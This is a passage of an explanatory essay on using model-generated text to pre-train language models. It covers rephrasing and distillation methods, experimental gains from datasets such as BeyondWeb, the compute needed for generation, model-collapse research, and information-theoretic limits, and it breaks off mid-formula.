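Many languages and subjects clearly have too little human-written text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, enough to train a compute-optimal model with about 5 million parameters. High-quality code, mathematics and medical text are also scarce, and developers want more of all three.

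## The case that synthetic text can stand in for human text

A developer who runs short of human text can use a language model to generate more training text. Yu and Xiong trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of web text and on rewritten versions of the same pages. It averaged 58.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for a model of the same size trained on 70 billion tokens of web text without repeats.

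Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produces. If it works as well as this result suggests, developers could keep enlarging their training sets after they run out of web text. But most synthetic text starts from human text, and the headline figures usually leave out the compute used to generate it.

### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest way to make synthetic text is to give a model a topic. A developer might ask for a page that explains to a 12-year-old why bread rises, and the model writes, "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which gets trapped in bubbles." Everything it writes comes from what it learned in training. The developer repeats this for millions of topics, varying the reader and the style. This is how the open model Mixtral wrote Cosmopedia, a public dataset of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories.

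In rephrasing, the developer has the model rewrite an existing document. Suppose a web page reads, "boiler man came tues, pressure was 0.6, shd be 1 to 1.5, topped it up, all good." The model could turn this into, "What should the pressure in a home boiler be? Between 1 and 1.5 bar. If it is lower, the system needs more water." Most of the facts come from the page, so a small model can do this, and the developer can ask for many versions of each page.

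A developer can also train a model to write new documents based on related ones. A program first represents the meaning of each document as a list of numbers and pairs documents whose numbers are close, such as a recipe and a reader's question about it. The developer trains the model to write the second document in each pair from the first, then runs it on the whole collection. Given a guide to pruning apple trees, the model might write a forum post by someone whose tree stopped bearing fruit after a hard pruning.

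In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) produces text to train a weaker one (the student). For example, a developer might ask the teacher when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. The teacher might write, "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15." The student trains to predict every token of this solution, so it learns the steps as well as the answer. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. A textbook page that a model writes from a topic prompt is also distillation if that model is stronger than the one trained on it.

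### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, described its own rephrased dataset, BeyondWeb, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). The company used models to rewrite good web pages in many formats, such as questions and answers or lessons.

The company trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It trained the baseline models only on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. For the others, 60% of the training tokens came from RedPajama and 40% from a synthetic dataset. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks.

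| Synthetic part of the training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Rephrasing as questions and answers only | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Nemotron-Synth (Nvidia) | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

With BeyondWeb in the mixture, the largest model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. The company bases its claim of 7.7 times faster training on this comparison.

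RedPajama is a weak baseline, though. BeyondWeb starts from pages that DatologyAI had already selected for quality, so part of the speed-up comes from filtering. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, also made by rephrasing selected pages, the speed-up is 2.7 times.

A smaller test avoids this problem by using the same good pages throughout. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on two passes over 10 billion tokens of these pages scored 45.5%. A model trained on one pass, plus 10 billion tokens of rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 49.2%, so replacing the second pass with rephrasings added 3.7 points.

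Rephrasing also made low-quality pages more useful. Training on a mix of good web text and low-quality pages gave a score of 45.6%, which rose to 48.6% when a model rewrote the low-quality pages first. Strict filters discard nearly all of the web, so rewriting the discarded pages could add a lot of training text.

The rephrasing model did not have to be large. A model with 1 billion parameters raised the score from 45.5% to 47.3%, one with 3 billion raised it to 48.8%, and one with 8 billion raised it to 49.2%. More capable models also did not write better training text. Of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, OLMo-2-7B produced the most useful rephrasings, although it had the lowest benchmark scores itself.

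DatologyAI also tested whether synthetic text beats repetition when human text is limited:

| 20 billion training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, read once | 46.2% |
| Web text and BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

The company concludes that well-made synthetic text can overcome the "data wall", the limit set by the supply of good text. But its test hardly involved a shortage. Training on the text twice lowered the score by only 0.7 points, which fits the finding of Muennighoff and colleagues that four passes do little harm. A developer needs to know what happens after 20 passes, when repetition no longer helps.

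### When human text is scarce

Three other teams tested synthetic text under a tighter limit. All of them compared it with repeating the human text many times.

| Method | Human text | Gain over repetition | Effect of generating more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked documents | 10 billion tokens | 2.3 points | Most scores peaked at 75 billion synthetic tokens |
| Linked documents | 50 billion tokens | 0.8 points | 125 billion synthetic tokens did better than 250 billion |
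| Simple rephrasing | 200 million tokens | Worth 1.48 times as much human text | Levelled off at about 32 versions per page |
| Long "megadocs" | 200 million tokens | Worth 1.64 to 1.80 times as much | Still improving at 32 versions |
| Specially trained generators | 0.8 to 4 billion tokens | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much | Improved for three rounds |

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired related documents and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to generate one document in each pair from the other. In the smaller experiment, every model trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline trained on the same 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times. A second model trained on 75 billion generated tokens once and the human text 12.5 times. A third trained on 200 billion different human tokens and beat the baseline by 5.5 points. The second model achieved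 42% of that gain. In the larger experiment, synthetic text provided just under half the gain from fresh human text.

Adding more synthetic text eventually stopped helping, partly because the total number of training tokens was fixed, so more synthetic text meant fewer passes over the human text. An automatic check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the human documents. The models improved despite these errors, but the errors could build up if later models train on such text, a risk known as model collapse.

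Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, reused the 200 million tokens from their ensemble tests. The best 300-million-parameter model they could train on that text, with any number of passes, had a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and using these rewrites in training lowered the loss to 3.41.

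Training programs normally shuffle such rewrites among unrelated pages. Kim's team instead joined all the versions of a page into one long document, a megadoc, with the original at the end. For a second kind of megadoc, they cut the page into pieces and had the model write, before each new piece, a short explanation of how it follows from the text so far. This second kind worked best. Its advantage in loss over simple rephrasing grew from 0.02 with four generated texts per page to 0.07 with 32.

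Megadocs seem to help mainly by delaying when the model starts to memorize its training text. With them, the model could train for about five times as many steps. When Kim and colleagues limited training to the settings that suited simple rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew as the researchers generated more text.

Yu and Xiong reported the largest gains. They trained two small generators, one to rephrase pages and one to turn them into other formats, such as questions and answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward the generators for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model in training could still learn from. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the generators, made a new batch of text and continued training.

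With 0.8 billion tokens of human text, a 400-million-parameter model using the method did as well as if it had read 34 billion different tokens. Repeating the human text alone was equivalent to 6.6 billion, so the method increased the useful supply by a factor of 5.2 over repetition. The factor fell to 3.7 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 for one with 2 billion. Each model had a tenth of the text that the compute-optimal recipe calls for.

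Reinforcement learning mattered a great deal. Prompting the same generators without it gave a factor of only 2.1, as did training them without the reward for faithfulness.

If these factors held for the largest models, the factor of 1.8 from megadocs would delay a shortage of text by about nine months, and a factor of 5.2 would delay it by about two years. But the largest of these experiments used 50 billion tokens of human text, and Microsoft used 600 times as much for MAI-Thinking-1.

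### Whether more generation keeps helping

Most of these gains level off as a model generates more text from the same source. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found the same pattern in a narrower task. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on text generated from 265 long stories, then asked it questions about them. Four common methods stopped improving by 700 million synthetic tokens, roughly 400 times the length of the stories. None did as well as letting the model look up passages while answering.

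A model trained on an equal mixture of generated questions and generated documents kept improving up to 700 million tokens and beat looking up passages by a relative 2.6%. The team also told the generator to focus each new document on a particular question, which raised the margin to 4.4%. They suspect their earlier documents had covered the same few topics in different words.

BeyondWeb gave a similar result in pre-training. In a trillion-token run with a 1-billion-parameter model, several less varied datasets began to lose their advantage over plain web text, while BeyondWeb's advantage kept growing. Developers can apparently postpone the plateau by generating more varied text, but none of these experiments shows by how much.

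A stronger generator doesn't always help much. When Han and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one, the generated documents became 4.5% more useful on average, but the generated questions improved by only 0.1%.

### What developers disclose

According to DatologyAI, rephrasing had become the dominant approach to synthetic pre-training data by 2025. It cites Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5, whose developers reported using rephrasing heavily or benefiting from it. It also lists Microsoft's Phi-4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose best synthetic part, Nemotron-Synth, has 1.5 trillion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, adds newer models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Nvidia. These lists show that the practice is common, but not how much it improved each model.

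The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for this model. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were text in other languages made in similar ways, and 0.8 trillion were code. At least three-quarters of this synthetic text is therefore rephrased human writing.

Developers often generate material to go with existing code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes generated code summaries, tests, code reviews and translations between programming languages. The developers found that synthetic code complements real code, particularly in smaller mixture-of-experts models.

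Few developers have tried to train models without any human text. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 mostly on synthetic textbooks, and it matched much larger models, but later Phi models used selected web pages again. *It's All Training* attributes this change to the textbooks' lack of variety. Microsoft has since pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic text.

Pleias trained models entirely on synthetic text. It started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had language models write almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning based on them. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 11 to 17 points higher than two models of the same size trained on human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. But it did much worse than Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

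### Better formatting

Some of the gain may come from presenting familiar material in the form that benchmarks use. Most benchmarks consist of questions, but only about 3% of web text is conversational. A model trained on millions of generated questions and answers has had more practice with the format.

Yu and Xiong's detailed scores suggest this happened in their experiment. Their 2-billion-parameter model beat the one trained on fresh web text by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but did 2.6 points worse on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues. The generators' reward for useful text may have encouraged this pattern, because the reward depended on a reference set of instructions and answers.

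Formatting cannot explain the whole advantage, though. Yu and Xiong gave their 1.1-billion-parameter model and the repetition baseline the same extra training on instructions and answers. The model trained on synthetic text led by 4.1 points before this extra training and by 3.7 points after it. It also had lower loss on ordinary web text. Kim's team likewise measured loss on ordinary web pages, where practice at answering questions should help little.

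DatologyAI tested formatting more directly by raising the share of real conversational text in a web corpus from under 4% to 50%. The average score rose by only 0.9 points.

Another possibility is that synthetic text helps because it is more concise. When DatologyAI asked an 8-billion-parameter model only to summarize web pages, adding the summaries to the training text raised the score from 45.5% to 46.7%. Cosmopedia, a dataset of textbooks and lessons written by a larger model, reached 47.1%, so summarizing alone provided most of the gain seen with Cosmopedia. Both scores were well below BeyondWeb's 50.4%.

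### The teacher's knowledge

Synthetic text may also carry knowledge from the model that wrote it. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its rewrites of a small collection can include facts that are not in the collection. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem in its test of continuations, which matched fresh web text but came from a model trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment.

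The same problem affects the comparison by Pleias. Pleias trained its question-writing and reasoning models on the outputs of a leading model, which the paper does not name. The models trained on human text got far less help of this kind, through a short round of extra training on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions.

Yang and colleagues' experiment largely rules out this explanation. Their generator was the baseline model, trained further on pairs of documents from the same 10 or 50 billion tokens. Only the program that matched the documents used an outside model. Yu and Xiong also repeated their test with a generator made from their own 400-million-parameter model, and the gain fell only slightly, from a factor of 5.2 to 4.8.

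Kim's team relied on Llama for their synthetic text, but the benefit of that text grew when they made the student model five times larger. If the text helped only by transferring Llama's knowledge, a student closer to Llama's ability should have gained less.

A model can improve by training on rewrites of text it has already been trained on, because ordinary training does not extract all the information in a text. For example, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that need "B is A". A rewrite that states the fact in the other direction fixes this without adding information. On this view, the useful supply of human text is larger than a count of tokens suggests.

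### Counting the generator's compute

Researchers usually call a comparison "compute-matched" if the models train on the same number of tokens. This leaves out the cost of writing the synthetic ones. By the rule from pre-training, a fuller count is

C ≈ 6SD + 2GT

where S is the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. G is the number of parameters in the generator, and T the number of tokens it reads and writes.

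If an 8-billion-parameter model did the rephrasing for BeyondWeb's largest run, and read about as many tokens as it wrote, the rephrasing would have taken 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP on top of the 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP the student used to match the baseline. Including that compute would reduce the speed-up from 7.7 times to 6.1 times. With a 3-billion-parameter rephraser, the speed-up would be about 7 times. But for a 1-billion-parameter student, the 8-billion-parameter rephraser would use about twice as much compute as the student's training.

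The correction for the compute used to generate text is larger in other studies. Pleias used a 12-billion-parameter model to write its questions. If a model of that size wrote all 80 billion tokens, this took at least 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times as much as training the 600-million-parameter model. Yang and colleagues list 2,500 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for generation in their smaller experiment, and 11,000 hours on Google's slower v5p chips for one training run. These are about equal after adjusting for the chips' peak speeds. The method also needs a fully trained model to start from, so the whole process takes roughly three times as much compute as the baseline, or about 2.4 times as much in the larger experiment.

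Yu and Xiong report that, for the same number of training tokens, generating synthetic text and training on it took 5 times as many GPU-hours as training on repeated text for the 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as many for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. The ratio falls because the generators stay small while the model being trained grows. A developer can also reuse the same synthetic text for many models.

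A developer with plenty of chips and too little text may be glad to use the extra compute that synthetic text requires, since more training passes over the same text would achieve little. But in that case synthetic text turns compute into better data, which does not show that developers can manage with less compute.

None of these figures includes the compute used to train an outside generator. By the 6ND rule, training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, 6,000 times as much as training the student in DatologyAI's smaller tests. Leaving this compute out makes sense when estimating a developer's costs, because anyone can download the model, but part of it belongs in an estimate of how much compute contributed to progress. Studies that count only the student's compute will attribute to better software a gain that partly came from the generator's compute.

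### Catching up and leading

Distillation can be a very efficient way for a developer who is behind to reach last year's frontier. Yang and colleagues note that text from a teacher model can be about seven times as effective as human text, but the student model's progress soon levels off near the teacher's ability. They cite research on distillation scaling laws for this limit.

The developer of the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. It can distill its model into smaller ones that cost less to run, but this does not raise the best score. It can also have its own models rewrite human text. The experiments without an outside teacher suggest that this works, though they used models with at most 3 billion parameters. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, it can generate many answers and keep those that pass a check, so the training text can be better than the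 model's typical output.

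## The case that training on synthetic text degrades models

Most of the successful experiments with synthetic text used a single round of generation. If developers train a long series of models, each on the output of the one before, rare content disappears and the models eventually get worse, which researchers call model collapse. It happens reliably in experiments that discard the human text at each step, and is much weaker or absent in most that keep it.

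### How repeated copying loses information

Suppose the heights in a population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures ten people and calculates the average and standard deviation of their heights. Those two numbers are the first "model". The researcher then throws away the measurements, draws ten simulated heights from the model, fits a new model to them and repeats the process.

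| Generation | Typical standard deviation | Share of people more than 20 cm from the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Real population | 10 cm | 4.6% |
| 5 | 7.5 cm | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5.6 cm | 0.04% |
| 20 | 3.2 cm | 1 in 4 billion |
| 50 | 0.6 cm | practically none |

Very tall and very short people disappear first, and by generation 50 everyone is nearly the same height. The model's average height also drifts by roughly 10 cm in a typical run.

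Chance alone causes the shrinkage. The usual estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is right on average, but its errors compound over generations. A 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of the original variance. With n people in each sample, the logarithm of the variance typically falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation. The variance halves in about 6 generations with samples of ten and in about 700 with samples of 1,000.

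If the sample starts at ten and doubles every generation, the typical variance falls by only about 20% in total, however long the process continues. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves more generally that collapse is certain in this kind of model unless the data grow fast enough or the researcher keeps the old data.

Text can lose information in the same way. If one document in a million mentions some fact, a random sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample that omits the fact never learns it, so the text it generates to train the next model is unlikely to include it.

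### The *Nature* experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the problem widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. It identifies three sources of error: chance in sampling, a model too simple to represent the data, and a training procedure that does not find the best fit.

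They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the 64 tokens following each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another.

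The outputs deteriorated badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more text about churches, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The measured damage was less dramatic. The metric was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the real articles, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 8 points or of 20 to 28. On either reading, the models still predicted the articles much better than the original OPT-125m did.

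In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly. These models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the best-known demonstration of collapse also suggests that a small amount of human text prevents most of it.

The generation method probably made the collapse worse. Shumailov's team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. When they penalized repetition to make the text more varied, perplexity doubled.

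### Replacing human text or adding to it

Developers rarely throw away their old training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep it. The researchers trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. In some series, they replaced the previous training set with the stories each model generated, and in the others they added those stories to it.

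Loss rose from generation to generation when new synthetic text replaced the earlier training data, but stayed the same or fell when the synthetic text was added to that data. This held for every model size and design tested.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the first model has error e, the error of the nth model is

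replacing: e × n

accumulating: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

| Generation | Error when replacing | Error when accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 1.63 |

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, and because the error is squared, its new noise adds only 1/n² as much error as the first batch's.

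The larger size of accumulated datasets does not alone explain the result. Language models trained on purely synthetic datasets of the same size still got worse, though more slowly than with smaller ones.

Models can also degrade when data accumulates. In the team's tests on pictures of faces, image models trained on accumulated data kept major features but stopped producing details such as glasses. In the regression formula, the hundredth model has a larger error than the first, despite having 100 times as much data. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth or less.

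Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they conclude that accumulation avoids it. Others use the term whenever additional data stops helping. *Position* (2025), a paper on the conflicting definitions, points out that collapse can "occur" and "not occur" given the same results.

### Whether a small synthetic share stops progress

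Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the broader definition. They argue that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main result, in simplified form, is

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of training examples, d is the number of inputs to the model, and σ² is the random noise in the answers. p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² is the average squared difference between the rule that generated the synthetic answers and the true rule. More data shrinks the first part of the error towards zero but leaves the second part unchanged.

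The result depends on strong assumptions: the model is a linear regression, the synthetic examples all share the same mistaken rule, and the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows. The error floor depends on the square of that share. The table assumes 1,000 inputs and sets σ² and c² to 1.

| Synthetic share | Error floor | Examples needed before the floor is the larger part of the error |
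|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10 million |

The claim about 1% is therefore correct within the theory, but the floor created by 1% synthetic data is only a ten-thousandth as high as the floor created by purely synthetic data.

The theory also compares a mixture with an all-real dataset of the same size, which a developer who has run out of human text cannot get. Suppose a developer has 10,000 real examples and can generate synthetic ones with c² = 0.1. Training on the real examples alone gives an error of 0.1. Adding 10,000 synthetic examples lowers the error to 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. Adding 90,000 instead gives 0.01 + 0.081 = 0.091, and with unlimited synthetic data the error returns to 0.1. An even mixture gives the lowest error in this case, so synthetic data can help even though it sets a floor on the error.

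Dohmatob's team also trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories. Adding synthetic stories made the models improve more slowly as the training data grew. The team expected the improvement to level off eventually, but in language models they mainly observed the slowdown. When they trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones at first, but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens.

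The language model Mixtral wrote the "real" stories in that test, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. Both experiments therefore measured how well small models copied text from larger ones. Human writing is more varied and could lose more when copied.

The order of training can matter as much as the synthetic share. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies a similar regression problem with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each example. If the synthetic and real examples arrive in random order, the error has a floor proportional to p², much as Dohmatob's team found. The floor disappears if all the synthetic examples come first, because enough real examples afterwards can correct what the model learned from them.

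When a model trains on synthetic data first and real data second, good synthetic data gives it a head start, and poor synthetic data leaves it with more to unlearn. Li and Zou derive an exact condition for when this order beats training on real data alone. Some developers use the opposite order and add synthetic reasoning examples after the initial pre-training. They want better reasoning than typical web text contains, so a theory that measures success by how well a model matches real data may not apply.

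### The largest controlled test

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary pre-training. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used over 100,000 GPU-hours to train more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

They used unfiltered English web pages from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produce three kinds of synthetic text. It rewrote some pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also drew up textbook outlines from web pages, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The team measured loss on other texts, including books, scientific papers, legal documents and film subtitles.

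| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text alone | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, in larger runs |
| Textbooks alone | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

Kang's team conclude that models trained on rephrased text show no sign of collapse at foreseeable scales, while those trained on generated textbooks show the pattern that the theory predicts. This may be because a rewritten page keeps most of the original's facts and some of its variety, whereas a chapter written from an outline depends much more on what the generator learned in training.

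The team also trained about 400 models with synthetic shares from 0% to 100% to find the best mixtures. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Because the best share was not always zero, these results suggest that adding synthetic text does not always do harm.

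More capable models did not always generate better training text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model worked no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. Kang's team compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, so part of the benefit came from cleaning up bad text, as with BeyondWeb.

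They also fitted scaling laws to estimate each dataset's irreducible loss, the E in the Chinchilla formula. Web text alone had the highest estimate, which is the opposite of what Dohmatob's theory suggests. But this is weak evidence, because even textbooks alone had a lower estimate than web text, though they did clearly worse in the actual runs.

For larger models, the fitted curves are less favorable to synthetic text. Rephrased text alone does worse than web text, a mixture with two-thirds rephrased text becomes slightly worse than one with a third, and the advantage of adding textbooks shrinks. Kang's team extended these curves from 3 billion parameters to 400 billion while keeping the training set at 50 billion tokens. Compute-optimal training at that size would take about 8 trillion tokens, so no developer would want to train a model this way. But both Dohmatob's team and Li and Zou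 found that larger models can suffer more from synthetic data, so the effect of model size should be tested at a realistic scale.

### What average loss can hide

A model can forget many rare facts while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a million depends on a certain fact, and the model's probability for the right token falls from 50% to 0.1%. The loss on that token rises by ln 500, or 6.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000062. Forgetting a thousand such facts would add 0.006, about 0.3% of Chinchilla's total loss.

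Kang's team found that their synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages. Loss was high on some words, including Danish and Turkish ones, that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training text. The web pages had the widest vocabulary and were closest to the test texts, yet models trained on mixtures with synthetic text had a lower average loss. Clearer writing apparently made up for the lost variety on average, but that doesn't help someone who needs the missing words.

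Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, measured forgetting directly. They gave models the start of a passage from the training text, with a true and a false continuation, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, and Parker (2026) describes it for general readers in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*.

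The main setup had six stages. At each stage, a model rewrote the whole training set, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. With fewer stages, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse.

Their remedy is to skip tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, because a model tends to be especially confident about its own writing. If the limit is 90% and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, that token has no effect on training. With this change, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

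Training a model on its own answers can also make its confidence less reliable, even when its overall accuracy barely changes. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its answers, five times in a row. Accuracy on a separate test slipped only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell by 60%. On the fifth of test questions where the model was most confident, accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.0%.

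The training procedure caused the change in entropy. In theory, a model that trains once on random samples of its own output should not change on average, because the adjustments from different samples cancel out. Sumit's team trained on each answer twice and cut off the least likely tokens when generating answers. When they did neither, entropy stayed flat, although they ran this test only once. The *Nature* experiment and *ForTIFAI* also trained for several passes on each generation's text, which may have made their models collapse faster.

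Other work suggests such hidden damage is common. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a model's predictions can become less varied and cover fewer rare cases while its loss and accuracy look stable or even improve.

Models can also learn factual errors from synthetic text. Yang and colleagues' models scored higher on average despite errors in the synthetic documents used to train them. But a model's benchmark score can rise because of extra practice, even as the model learns false claims about subjects the benchmark does not cover.

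### Whether real training meets these conditions

Collapse is most severe when researchers replace all the human text with synthetic text, generate only the most probable continuations, skip filtering and repeat the process many times. Developers generally avoid replacing all the human text because they keep their archives of it. Most of their synthetic text is rephrased from human pages, and they usually filter it.

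The number of generations matters less if each one has contact with reliable data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, if that other model learns only from stable sources. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent collapse. This is compatible with Dohmatob's claim about 1% synthetic data, because King's College London is describing models that degenerate into gibberish, while Dohmatob is describing models that stop improving.

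Filtering helps too, but the model's own confidence may be a poor basis for choosing which outputs to keep. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that, under certain assumptions, keeping only a model's most confident outputs prevents collapse. But in a single run, Sumit and colleagues found that this kind of selection made overconfidence worse.

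Developers have less control over web text than over text they generate themselves, and they often cannot tell which pages a model wrote or how many earlier models influenced it. If the simplified regression formula applied, the roughly 10% of web pages with significant signs of AI writing would create an error floor 1% as high as that of purely synthetic text. At the 35% estimated for newly published pages, the floor would be 12% as high.

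The risk is greatest for recent events and for languages with little human text. A developer who looks only at average loss could miss the damage, because both make up a small part of most test collections. The experiments so far are also limited, since Kang's team tested only one generation of synthetic text, and the studies that ran several generations used small models or small datasets.

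## Whether generated data can teach a model anything new

Generated data can teach a model something new if it includes computed consequences that the model could not easily reach, or if a checker has separated right answers from wrong ones. It cannot supply facts about the world that are in neither the training data nor the checker.

### The argument that it cannot

The strict case against synthetic data rests on a theorem. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set it out formally. In words, it goes like this:

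1. A trained model depends only on its training data and on random choices during training.
2. The text it generates depends only on the model and on more random choices.
3. No processing of data, random or not, can increase the information that the data contain about the world.
4. A new model that learns only from this text therefore cannot know more about the world than the model that wrote it.

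The third statement is the theorem, known as the data-processing inequality. If X is what the model should learn about, D is the data and Z is the trained model, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here, I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a thermometer shows only whole degrees, no calculation on the reading alone can recover the tenths. Adding random digits makes the reading look more precise but adds no information about the temperature.

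When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, the inequality applies to every round, so the model's information about X cannot increase. Sampling errors usually reduce it, which is one explanation for model collapse.

### What the theorem ignores

The theorem is correct, but its definition of information ignores how much computing it takes to work something out. Someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told that 8,051 = 83 × 97, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. Anyone else has to search for the factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, that search is extremely hard, but multiplying them takes a fraction of a second. A program can therefore pick primes, multiply them and write each product followed by its factors, which gives a model millions of solved problems that it could not have solved itself.

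Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computation. Among all the programs that can predict the data X within a time limit, they take the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

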